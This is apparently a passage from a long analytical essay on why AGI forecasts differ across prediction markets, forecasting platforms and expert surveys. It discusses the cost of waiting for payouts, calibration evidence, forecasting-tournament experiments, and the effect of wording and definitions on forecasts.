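If every trader agreed that the chance was 45%, none would have a reason to trade at prices between 38 and 53 cents, so the price could stay anywhere in that band. The width of the band is 1 − d, or 15 points. That corresponds to about a year and a half on a forecast that gains 9 points a year, and about seven years on one that gains 2.

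The band is also lopsided. For an event with a 2% chance, the same person would buy Yes only below 1.7 cents but wouldn't bet on No until Yes cost more than 16 cents. An unlikely event can therefore stay overpriced for a long time, because the profit from correcting the price is smaller than the interest the money would earn in savings over four years. For a likely event, the band lies mostly below the true chance. The long wait for a payout therefore allows prices to drift towards the middle from either end.

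Price floors add a little to this for very unlikely events. Kalshi's contracts trade between 1 and 99 cents, so a bet on an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance still costs at least 1 cent. This matters for contracts with deadlines a few weeks away, when the true chance of an announcement may be well under 1%.

### Interest, early payouts and better uses for the money

Two features of real contracts narrow the band. The first is interest. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions, and Polymarket has paid "holding rewards" on some long-running markets, though either can change its rate and not every market qualifies. Waiting costs a trader only the difference between the return they want and the rate the exchange pays, so a trader who wants 4% and is paid 3% loses about 1% a year.

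The second is that Yes can pay early. A contract on whether a company will announce AGI before 2030 can settle soon after the announcement, while a bet on No has to wait until the deadline. If an announcement made before the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the four years, a winning Yes contract pays after two years on average. This raises the lower edge of the band and leaves the upper edge unchanged.

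The table shows the band for a trader who believes the chance is 45%.

| Return the trader wants | Interest the exchange pays | When Yes pays | Buys Yes below | Buys No when Yes is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | at the deadline | 38 cents | 53 cents |
| 4% | none | when the event happens | 42 cents | 53 cents |
| 4% | 3% | when the event happens | 44 cents | 47 cents |
| 10% | none | when the event happens | 37 cents | 63 cents |
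| 10% | 3% | when the event happens | 39 cents | 58 cents |

The band almost disappears for a patient trader who receives interest. Trading fees then matter about as much as the wait. Kalshi charges 7 cents × q × (1 − q) per contract, or about 1.7 cents at a price of 45 cents, and traders on either side have to allow for that fee.

The last two rows probably describe many active traders better. Someone who thinks they can make 10% a year by betting on elections and company news won't accept 4% on a contract that settles in 2030. Interest from the exchange doesn't change what they could earn elsewhere on the same site.

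Traders could sell the contract before the 2030 deadline if the price rises. But the next buyer will also have to wait, and so will offer less. Selling early helps a trader who expects others to come to agree with them, but not one who thinks the price will stay wrong until the contract settles.

Disagreement also limits the problem. Suppose our five people have equal budgets and care only about expected profit, as in Manski's model. If they want no return for waiting, the price is 40 cents. If they want 4% a year and Yes pays at the deadline, the price barely moves, because the people at 10%, 20%, 60% and 90% still bet. If they want 10%, the price rises to about 46 cents and the people at 30% and 60% stop trading, so the price comes from the three people with the most extreme views.

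### What a dollar is worth after AGI

A Yes bet on AGI pays out only in a world where somebody has announced or built it. Some people argue that money will be worth less in that world, because goods will be abundant, governments will replace the economic system, or humanity won't survive. If so, the price of Yes would understate the probability that traders assign to AGI.

Call m the value to a trader of a dollar in the world with AGI, compared with a dollar in the world without it. Ignoring interest, the trader is indifferent between Yes and No at a price of:

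m × p / (m × p + 1 − p)

If a trader thinks the chance of AGI is 45% and values a dollar after AGI half as much as a dollar without it, their break-even price for a Yes share is 29 cents. They would bet on No if Yes cost more than that.

But money could also be worth more after AGI. Suppose a programmer expects to be half as rich if AGI arrives, because it will do their job. With the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz use, a dollar in that world is worth twice as much to them, so they would pay up to 62 cents, as insurance, for a contract they think has a 45% chance of paying. A shareholder in AI companies who also thinks the chance is 45%, but expects AGI to double their wealth, would sell Yes at any price above 29 cents.

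The programmer and the shareholder could therefore trade at 45 cents, both believing that the chance is 45%. If the price moved because more shareholders joined the exchange, it would look the same as if people had changed their minds about AI. Wolfers and Zitzewitz exclude this possibility by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet. This assumption is reasonable for many contracts, but AGI could change most people's income.

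The argument that money will lose its value also depends on the contract's terms. The winner of a Kalshi contract can spend the money in the week of the announcement, when the economy has probably changed little. Any large effect on jobs or prices could come years later. The argument is much stronger for a question about superintelligence, or about AI that has already transformed the economy.

AI Impacts' objection about extinction still applies if the catastrophe comes before the payout. But a trader who expects extinction a few years after AGI can still collect in between, and might mind the wait for 2030 less than other people because they don't expect to need savings for old age. So even the direction of the bias is hard to determine on existing contracts. The effect on announcement contracts is probably smaller than that of the cost of waiting, at least for traders who want high returns.

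### How accurate long-dated prices have been

Past contracts can show whether prices drift towards the middle when the payout is far away. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) used 353 million trades in about 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025, to check whether prices were *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, contracts priced at 70 cents paid out about 70% of the time.

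Le measured this by converting each price into odds, taking the logarithm and calculating a slope that shows how strongly the result predicted the outcome. A slope of 1 means the prices were about right, apart from any general tendency to overprice or underprice Yes. A slope above 1 means they were too close to 50 cents, so cheap contracts paid out less often than their price implied and expensive ones more often.

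On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before. Earlier research had also found that this bias grows with time to payout. For trades more than a month ahead, the slope was 1.74 for sports, 1.73 for politics, 1.20 for finance and 0.96 for entertainment.

If the average slope applied to Kalshi's OpenAI ladder, correcting the prices would lower the chance of an announcement before 2027 from 15% to about 9%, before 2028 from 26% to 20%, and before 2030 from 44% to 42%. The slope for politics would lower them to about 5%, 14% and 40%. The correction is large for the cheap contracts and small for the one near 50 cents, so the ladder's median date would move much less than the chance of AGI in the next year or two.

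The same correction would raise the any-company contract's price for AGI before 2030 from 71% to about 77%. That would widen the June 2026 gap between Kalshi and Metaculus, so this bias doesn't explain why Kalshi's number was so much higher.

The findings fit the idea that traders leave small mispricings alone when the payout is distant. But Le's data can't separate this explanation from the other possible ones he lists, including people's taste for risk, their tendency to misjudge small probabilities, and strong disagreement among traders.

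His figures also may not apply well to AGI, because he has no category for AI and his longest time range is "more than a month", which groups a contract with five weeks left with one that has three years left. If the bias keeps growing with time, 1.32 is too low for a contract that settles in 2030. On the other hand, roughly half of the variation in slopes across subjects, trade sizes and time ranges was noise, after he accounted for trades in the same event not being independent.

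In Kalshi's political markets, Le found a slope of 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. Prices were therefore further from the actual outcomes when trades were weighted by size than when they all counted equally. This effect was much weaker on Polymarket and nearly absent in sports, so it isn't a general argument against weighting by money, but it does suggest that giving the richest of our five people triple weight needn't make the answer better.

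A market's size can also distort its price. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites research on Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election. Early in the contract's ten-month life, an order of a given size moved the price more than ten times as far as it did near the end. After the televised debate in June 2024, the price jumped by 11 cents, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. So even a heavily traded contract can be 9 points away from its price a few hours later. An AGI contract with few traders could stay that far off for longer, since fewer people are watching it.

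## Experiments and surveys that change one factor at a time

The same set of beliefs can produce a median, an average and a contract price that differ, but we can't work out from theory how much they differ in practice. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different forecasting methods. Random assignment spreads gamblers, political experts and careless people about evenly across the groups, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the method.

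### Prediction markets against polls

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Five university groups competed on 500 questions, such as which countries the World Health Organization would declare free of Ebola by a certain date, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania won, and it also used the tournament to compare ways of collecting forecasts.

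Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported the main comparison of prediction markets and polls in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other and collected forecasts on 261 events over two seasons. The market had an order book, as Kalshi does, but people traded with play money and competed to rank highly by earnings. People in the polls entered probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed for the best Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened.

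For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2 × (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way.

In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers. But the team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, then corrected the result for a predictable bias. Both comparisons used the same answers, so which method was more accurate depended on how the researchers combined and adjusted them.

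A follow-up in the third season shows how much each step contributed. The researchers required 535 traders to state their own probability before each order went through, so the same people, with the same information, produced both a market price and a set of stated beliefs. The 113 questions stayed open for 102 days on average and covered subjects such as whether China would seize the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea.

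| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| Also giving more weight to people with accurate records | 0.217 |
| Also pushing the result towards 0% or 100% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

The fully adjusted beliefs were slightly more accurate than the price, but the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.15). It was roughly equivalent to giving the right answer a 67.6% chance instead of 66.3%. Averaging the price with the adjusted beliefs beat the price alone on 85% of the questions, so people's stated beliefs contained some information that their trading hadn't put into the price.

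To weight people by past accuracy, the researchers scored each person from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, then raised the score to the fourth power. Someone who scored 0.5 therefore counted one-sixteenth as much as the best forecaster, and the worst forecaster counted one ten-thousandth as much.

The last adjustment, called *extremizing*, replaced the average p with p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into about 84%. Suppose three analysts all start at 50% and each finds an independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces would be at about 93%. If the analysts had all read the same report, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

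It is hard to say which case is closer to AGI forecasting, where most people read about the same new models but differ in what else they know. The researchers could choose an exponent of 2 because it had worked on the previous year's questions, but nobody has a set of resolved long-term AGI questions to choose one from. The choice matters a lot, because the same formula with an exponent of 2 would turn Metaculus's June 2026 estimate of 30% for AGI before 2030 into about 16%. If Kalshi's estimate stayed at 71%, the gap between them would grow from 41 points to 55, even though no one's beliefs had changed.

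Extremizing did not improve the market prices in this experiment, but Le's data on Kalshi suggest that prices on distant events are too close to 50 cents, which extremizing would correct. Both findings could be right, because the tournament's traders used play money and mostly had to wait only a few months for questions to resolve.

People's orders also differed from the beliefs they had just stated. The correlation was 0.66, and 16% of orders were at prices where traders expected to lose money by their own estimates. This share was 28% for orders that reversed an earlier bet and 13% for new bets, perhaps because some people accepted a poor price to lock in a profit. Ten of the 535 people placed about a third of all orders, so the price depended heavily on a few traders.

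In *Crowd prediction systems* (2024), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues tested whether an automated market maker like Manifold's does better than an order book. They randomly assigned 664 people to an order-book market and 679 to one with a market maker, over a season of 147 questions. The market maker's prices were more accurate, especially when a question had few traders or had only just opened.

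This result favours Manifold's mechanism for AGI markets with ten or twenty traders, but it may depend on how well funded the program is. In the experiment, buying 100 shares moved the price from 50 to about 60.

### Play money against real money

The best-known comparison of play-money and real-money prediction markets began with a bet. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran the play-money site NewsFutures, recalled in a column for Jewish World Review that he had challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to show that real-money markets were more accurate than his. Wolfers bet a California wine against a French one.

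*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared prices on NewsFutures and TradeSports, a real-money exchange, for 208 American football games in autumn 2003. It used the last price before noon on the day of each game. The price for the losing team averaged 43.6 on NewsFutures and 43.9 on TradeSports, a negligible difference. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human participants. After fourteen weeks, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th.

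The two sites' prices for the same game differed by 3.4 points on average. Their rules were identical and the result was only hours away, so this estimates the platform effect under easy conditions. The difference is about a twelfth of the 41-point gap between Kalshi and Metaculus.

Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets*, found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets for events other than team sports. These included the daily direction of the Dow Jones share index and a small set of other events, from politics to tennis and golf. They found no significant difference for baseball, basketball and hockey.

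Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that real-money and play-money sites are both accurate on football games because traders on either can look up bookmakers' odds. They also suggested that better-informed people have more to gain on subjects without public odds, so they go where they can win real money. If so, football was a poor test of whether real money improves accuracy. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues thought the sites weren't both simply following the bookmakers, because their prices differed.

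The two teams also disagreed about who ends up with influence. Rosenbloom and Notz argued that losers on a real-money site eventually run out of money and leave, while losers on a play-money site stay. NewsFutures gave more play money to anyone whose balance fell too low. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues argued that the only way to get rich in play money is to predict well, whereas people can bet real money that came from a good salary or an inheritance. Some NewsFutures traders had built up 20,000 times their starting sum.

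Film markets allowed a test of both arguments outside sport. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2008), in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, compared forecasts of box office takings for 19 films on the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange and the real-money Iowa Electronic Market. The average error was 31% on the play-money site and 41% on the real-money one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The errors on the two sites were also highly correlated, at 0.93.

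Gruca and colleagues found no sign that skilled traders had gradually taken over the play-money site, either. Its forecasts for 568 films released from 1999 to 2002 did not become significantly more accurate over the years. The researchers attribute this to rapid growth in the number of newcomers, which diluted the influence of experienced traders.

But this was a weak test of the effect of real money. Many of the Iowa traders were students, and in nine of the markets the organisers had given all of them $5 or $10 to trade with. They may have taken more risks with that money than with their own savings.

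None of these comparisons assigned people at random, so they can't separate the effect of money from the effect of the people it attracts. Suppose that risking money makes people more careful and cuts their forecasting error by 2 points, but real-money sites attract gamblers whose error is 2 points higher. Sites with and without real money would look equally accurate, and we would wrongly conclude that money has no effect. Researchers could randomly assign people to a real-money market and give them money to trade with, but as the Iowa students show, a gift may not affect people as their own savings would.

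The football studies also don't test the main reason to expect money to matter for AGI forecasts, which is the long wait for a payout. A bet on Sunday's game pays out that evening, so traders lose almost nothing by waiting. These studies therefore can't show whether real money still does as well as play money when the payout is four years away.

### Different people, same question

In the fourth season of the IARPA tournament, Atanasov and colleagues compared markets with team polls, each with an ordinary crowd and with a smaller crowd of *superforecasters*, people who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season. This design separates the effect of the forecasting method from the effect of the crowd. The table shows the average Brier score for each of the four combinations on 136 questions.

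| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market with a market maker | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, fully adjusted | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Replacing the ordinary crowd with superforecasters improved the score by 0.042 in the market and 0.047 in the poll. Replacing the market with the poll improved it by only 0.012 for the ordinary crowd and 0.017 for the superforecasters, and neither improvement was statistically significant. The effect of each change barely depended on the other. Even a simple average of the superforecasters' answers was more accurate than the fully adjusted poll of the ordinary crowd.

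The ordinary forecasters were randomly assigned to the market or the poll, but many superforecasters chose for themselves. Of the 107 who had been superforecasters the season before, 85 chose the polls. The second column could therefore partly reflect which forecasters preferred which system.

These scores show which crowd was closer to the truth, but not whether two crowds would give different numbers for AGI. To find that out, we need different groups to answer the same AGI question. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

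In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 80% for both groups. Assuming most panellists do agree by then, experts gave a median year of 2050 and superforecasters 2047.

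That is a gap of three years, while Kalshi's traders and Metaculus's forecasters were at least four years apart in the same month. Both panel groups also gave dates at least fourteen years later than Metaculus's median of February 2033, though part of this difference must come from the panel's stricter definition.

The gap looks even smaller in probabilities. An 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with half of that probability falling by 2050, implies about a 40% chance by 2050. Spreading the other 40 points evenly over the rest of the century gives 0.8 points a year, so a three-year gap equals only 2 or 3 points. It could be perhaps twice that if the panel thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in the 2040s than in later decades, but it would still be far below 41 points.

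The experts' median of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. By the same arithmetic, including that chance would move their median to around 2062, if the remaining probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2100. Metaculus's 2033 and the experts' 2050 are therefore different kinds of median.

The panel's three groups were further apart on a narrower question. The institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If Kalshi's traders think more like the public than like superforecasters, differences in who is forecasting could matter much more than the three-year gap suggests.

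Individuals within a group also disagree a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose experts' individual median years for AGI typically lie about 12 years from the group's average. The median of 60 random experts would then usually be within about 2 years of the whole group's, and sometimes 4 years off. The newest 60 or so forecasts may hold half the weight in Metaculus's harder AGI question, so a difference of a few years could come just from who happened to update.

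### Same people, different wording

The largest gap in these studies comes from a change in wording. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant that machines could fully take over every occupation.

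The combined forecasts gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor, the dates were 2037 and 2116. The 50% dates are 69 years apart, although both questions ask what is technically feasible, not when companies would replace their workers.

An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. The second milestone should therefore arrive no later than the first, but these researchers put it decades later. Perhaps the word "task" makes people think of writing code or answering questions, while "occupation" makes them think of nurses and plumbers.

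Linear interpolation between the published dates gives about a 15% chance of full automation by 2047, compared with 50% for high-level machine intelligence. The wording alone produces this 35-point gap, which is nearly as large as the gap between Kalshi and Metaculus. The gap also shows that a definition can change forecasts in ways that its meaning doesn't logically justify, because people may respond to the examples it brings to mind.

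The 2023 dates are now outdated because AI has advanced a great deal since then. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, the median forecast was 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation. A year later, the medians had moved 13 and 48 years earlier, to 2047 and 2116, but were still far apart.

AI Impacts also randomly varied the form of the question, asking some people for the year by which a milestone would reach a certain probability and others for the probability that it would arrive by a certain year. People who named a year tended to expect AI earlier, though someone with one consistent forecast would give matching answers. Metaculus users forecast dates and Kalshi traders price fixed deadlines, so on this evidence we would expect Metaculus to give the earlier date. In June it gave the later one, so something else must have outweighed this effect.

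Changing the wording between surveys makes it harder to see whether opinion has changed. AI Impacts notes in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that in 2019 other researchers ran a follow-up to its 2016 survey but changed many of the questions. If researchers give a later date in such a survey, they may expect slower progress in AI than before, or the difference may come only from the new wording.

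Wording can also mislead the people who report the results. A question may ask panellists to predict what the panel will say rather than what will happen. Someone who expects 25% of panellists to describe progress in 2030 as "rapid" doesn't necessarily think there's a 25% chance of rapid progress. They might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to exaggerate it. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report on the first LEAP results because of a confusion of this kind, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

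### From months to decades

The typical question in the IARPA tournament lasted 82 days, and only a quarter lasted more than 153. In the third season, prices were more accurate than the adjusted beliefs just before a question closed, but their relative accuracy worsened by about 0.014 Brier points for each month remaining. The two methods were therefore equally accurate about three months before the answer when buyers and sellers agreed closely on the price, and about seven weeks before when the best offers to buy and sell were 10 cents apart.

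The trend can't continue for long. Four years from the answer, it would make prices score 0.63 worse than beliefs, so prices would be much less accurate than always saying 50%, which scores 0.5. The experiment suggests that polls work better than markets when the answer is many months away, but we can't use it to estimate how much better they would be for an AGI question that settles in 2030.

The study also doesn't show that waiting for a payout made the prices less accurate. Reluctance to tie up money should mainly push prices towards the middle, but the researchers found that beliefs were more accurate than prices early on mostly because they better separated events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Waiting could still matter on Kalshi, though, because people who tie up their savings until 2030 have much more at stake than traders who give up play money for three months.

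Weighting forecasters by their record is harder to apply to AGI, because nobody has a record of predicting its arrival. Their record on short-term AI questions could be used instead, but it may not show which side of a disagreement forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts had answered in 2022. The questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups were about equally accurate.

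LEAP's questions about software tasks have the same problem, even before the answers are known. At the time of the survey, AI could manage tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. Experts forecast that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. At the pace implied by any of these forecasts, AI would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. Yet the median date for eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Because the forecasts for 2026 are so close, the result will hardly distinguish the groups, and they will still disagree about the following decade.

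The wording results, such as the 35-point gap between forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same event, apply more directly to AGI because they don't depend on knowing who was right. The gap may be smaller on a forecasting platform, because Metaculus forecasters can compare its AGI questions and correct inconsistencies, while researchers filling in a survey have little reason to go back and check their answers.

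## Different definitions of AGI on the same platform

Metaculus, Kalshi and Manifold each list several AGI questions with different criteria. Comparing two questions on one platform keeps the mechanism and incentives the same, so it shows most clearly how the definition affects real AGI forecasts. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI about a 60% chance of arriving before 2030 and the first general AI system about 30%. That 30-point difference is nearly three-quarters as large as the 41-point gap between Kalshi and Metaculus.

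### What the two Metaculus questions require

An early version of Metaculus's weaker question was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, though its author admitted that the tests set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another question on the site. Metaculus later changed the wording in the title to "weakly general AI" and kept the four tests. Old and new headlines about Metaculus's AGI date may therefore refer to different questions.

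| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on a Winograd test, which requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects |
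| Maths or code | Match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt |
| Game or robot | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
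| Human yardstick | A typical college-educated person can easily do all of it | At least some people can do each part |

Both questions require a single unified system. For the weaker one, this means the program playing the game must also be able to report its progress or explain its reasoning on a maths problem, so a developer can't bundle four specialised programs together.

The weaker question can resolve after a demonstration or a credible statement by a system's developers. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle it by majority vote. The answer is the date the public could first read about the system, even if the vote comes much later, so forecasters have good reason to leave some probability on past dates. For the harder question, Metaculus's administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed.

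The harder question has also become slightly easier to meet. By February 2026, Metaculus had dropped the condition that the system must score at least 75% in every MMLU subject, which Manifold's copy still includes. Removing a condition cannot delay the milestone, but the median moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to April 2033 in February 2026, so something other than the rule change must have caused the shift.

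### How the two medians moved

The readings below come from copies of Metaculus's pages. The last column is the time between the two medians.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | |
| 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 7 months |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 | |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
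| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The weaker question's median shifted to a date 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, then to one almost a year earlier by October. The harder question's median had shifted even more before the table begins. On 22 February 2025 Metaculus's median for it was 4 April 2030. In under nine months that date moved back by more than three years, and over the following year it returned most of the way.

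The gap between the two questions' median dates shrank with every reading, but the gap between their probabilities of AGI before 2030 didn't. In October 2026 the probability was just over 75% for the weaker question and about 42% for the harder one, a difference of about 34 points, compared with 30 in June. The choice of definition therefore mattered more in October than in June for pricing a contract with a 2030 deadline.

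### Why the weaker date moved later while AI improved

AI systems improved a lot between August 2025 and July 2026, yet forecasters pushed back the date for the easier milestone. Part of the reason is that a median forecast can move later simply because the event hasn't happened yet. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to arrive on Monday, Tuesday or Friday. The median is Tuesday. If the parcel hasn't come by Tuesday night, the median becomes Friday, even though nothing about the courier has changed.

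When a forecast puts a lot of probability in the near future and the milestone doesn't arrive, its median date also moves later. On 31 August 2025, the forecast for Anthony's question gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates gives about a 36% chance of arrival by late July 2026. If the milestone hadn't arrived by then, the median of the remaining 64% would be around the middle of 2029.

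The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, almost a year before that. So forecasters may have become more optimistic about AI even as their published date moved later. But many people don't update their forecasts, and old forecasts with probability on past dates would also keep the median early, so the calculation can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The harder question provides a check because very little of its probability was on dates before July 2026. In November 2025, it had only a 25% chance of resolving by October 2028. Between November and July, its median moved about eight months earlier, while the weaker question's moved about nine months later. We'd expect this if the crowd became somewhat more optimistic and the weaker question lost probability as early dates passed without it resolving.

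Other explanations are conjecture. One is that the weaker question names tests that few people still run. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, last took place in 2019, and its judges never awarded the silver medal. A modern language model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT papers, so a company might have to train a model without them to satisfy the rule. Companies have little commercial reason to do this, or to have their best chatbot play a 1984 video game for 100 hours.

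The Turing test might also get harder for commercial systems as their makers improve them. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can ask for something the maker has trained the system to refuse, and the refusal would reveal that the system is a machine. Companies also train chatbots to admit that they are machines. A system could therefore become much more capable without getting better at this test.

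If many forecasters had come to think nobody would ever run the tests, we'd expect them to put more probability on very late dates. There was a small sign of this between 18 July and 31 August 2025, when the probability on dates after 2200 rose from 1.5% to 2.3%. But by October 2026, the 75th percentile date had moved earlier, from June 2030 to November 2029. Outdated tests may explain why some individuals give late dates, but they don't seem to have driven the median.

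The factors that users post next to the questions don't help much. In February 2026, the most popular one for the harder question, with 83 votes, was a war between China and Taiwan, which was labeled as making AGI arrive *earlier*. Strong US regulation of AI, with 50 votes, had the same label. Perhaps people clicked the wrong direction, or voted for the factor without looking at the label.

### Two announcement contracts on Kalshi

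Kalshi has one ladder of markets on whether OpenAI will announce AGI and another on whether any company will. An OpenAI announcement would count in both, so the difference between their prices for the same date is roughly the chance that another company will announce AGI by then and OpenAI won't.

The 27-point difference is between prices from April and June, and readings taken six days apart differ by less. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives 57% for any company before 2030 on 28 March, 13 points above the OpenAI contract's 44% on 3 April. By 17 June, the difference had grown to 25 points, with a third-party price tracker showing 70% for any company and 45% for OpenAI.

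The OpenAI price hardly changed in those eleven weeks, so traders don't seem to have become much more optimistic about AI in general. But the implied chance that another company would announce AGI before 2030 if OpenAI didn't rose from 23% at March and April prices to 45% at June prices. The definition effect can therefore roughly double in a few months even when neither contract's wording changes.

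The any-company contract can have a higher price than the OpenAI contract even if traders don't believe any rival is close to OpenAI. Under the rules that Solflare reproduces, a private company counts if at least two major business news outlets have covered it. Ten small companies, each with an independent 2.5% chance of announcing AGI, would raise the total from 44% to about 56%, as would three large ones with an 8% chance each. The any-company price depends heavily on how tempted the most eager company will be to announce AGI.

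A vague announcement by OpenAI could in principle settle the OpenAI contract as "yes" and leave the any-company contract open, because the wording of their rules differs. The any-company contract requires a company to say outright that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and it excludes phrases such as "AGI-level" and "near-AGI". The OpenAI contract requires OpenAI to announce that it has "attained AGI" and, in Solflare's version, has no list of excluded phrases. Traders apparently consider it unlikely that only the OpenAI contract would settle as "yes", or at least less likely than an announcement by another company.

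Prices this far from settlement are also noisy. On 28 March the any-company ladder gave a 51% chance of an announcement before April 2028 and a 48% chance before July 2028. These can't both be right, because the second period includes the first. A trader could have bought "yes" on July for 48 cents and "no" on April for 49 cents, and collected at least a dollar whatever happened. But Kalshi's fees on the two trades would have been about 3.5 cents, more than the guaranteed profit of 3 cents before fees, so traders had little incentive to correct the prices.

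The ladder's shape also changed in a way that's hard to explain by news about AI. In March, its prices implied a 1% chance that the first announcement would come in 2029 and a 5% chance that it would come in 2030. In June, they implied 7% and 2%. Errors of a few points in each contract could produce this change. A difference of 13 or 25 points between definitions is probably too large to be an error, but a difference of 3 points is too small to mean much.

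Both contracts let the companies decide what counts as AGI, so neither shows what Kalshi's traders think about any particular capability. If Kalshi listed a contract on a system passing Metaculus's tests, the price would show how much of the 41-point gap comes from the announcement rule.

A Metaculus question on whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 that it had developed AGI comes closer to this comparison. On 4 November 2025, its 371 forecasters gave it a 1% chance. Two months earlier, the Metaculus crowd had put almost 25% on weakly general AI arriving by the end of the year. Announcement rules are therefore not always easier to satisfy. The comparison is rough, because only eight weeks of 2025 remained by November and because the question on weakly general AI can resolve with a date in the past, while the question on a lab's claim resolves yes or no.

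### The spread among Manifold's markets

Manifold users can create as many AGI questions as they like, so the platform has the widest range of definitions and judges. The five Manifold markets below also have very different crowds.

| Manifold market | What decides it | Traders | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI by the end of 2025 | Agreement among "industry experts" | 268 | 29% (March 2025) |
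| AGI before 2028 | A system that can do any intellectual task a person can | not shown | 47% (February 2025) |
| Copy of Metaculus's harder question | Metaculus's older criteria | 23 | Average year 2036.4 (April 2026) |
| AGI by 2030 | Expert level in at least five fields | 10 | 50% (May 2026) |
| AGI When? | A high-quality, adversarial Turing test | about 1,100 | Average year 2046 (May 2026) |

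The first two rows are fairly comparable because both markets had the same deadline. In February 2025, the market on AGI arriving before 2026, from the same series as the 47% one, stood at 14%. About a month later, the market on *weak* AGI by the end of 2025 stood at 29%. The looser definition seems to have added about 15 points, though a month of news and a different set of traders could account for some of the difference.

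The 47% is much harder to compare with a later figure. The column in The Information reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036. In February 2025, the series on AGI by each year gave a 47% chance of AGI before 2028 and 57% before 2029, so its median was around April 2028. A reader could easily conclude that Manifold's bettors had pushed their forecast back by eight years.

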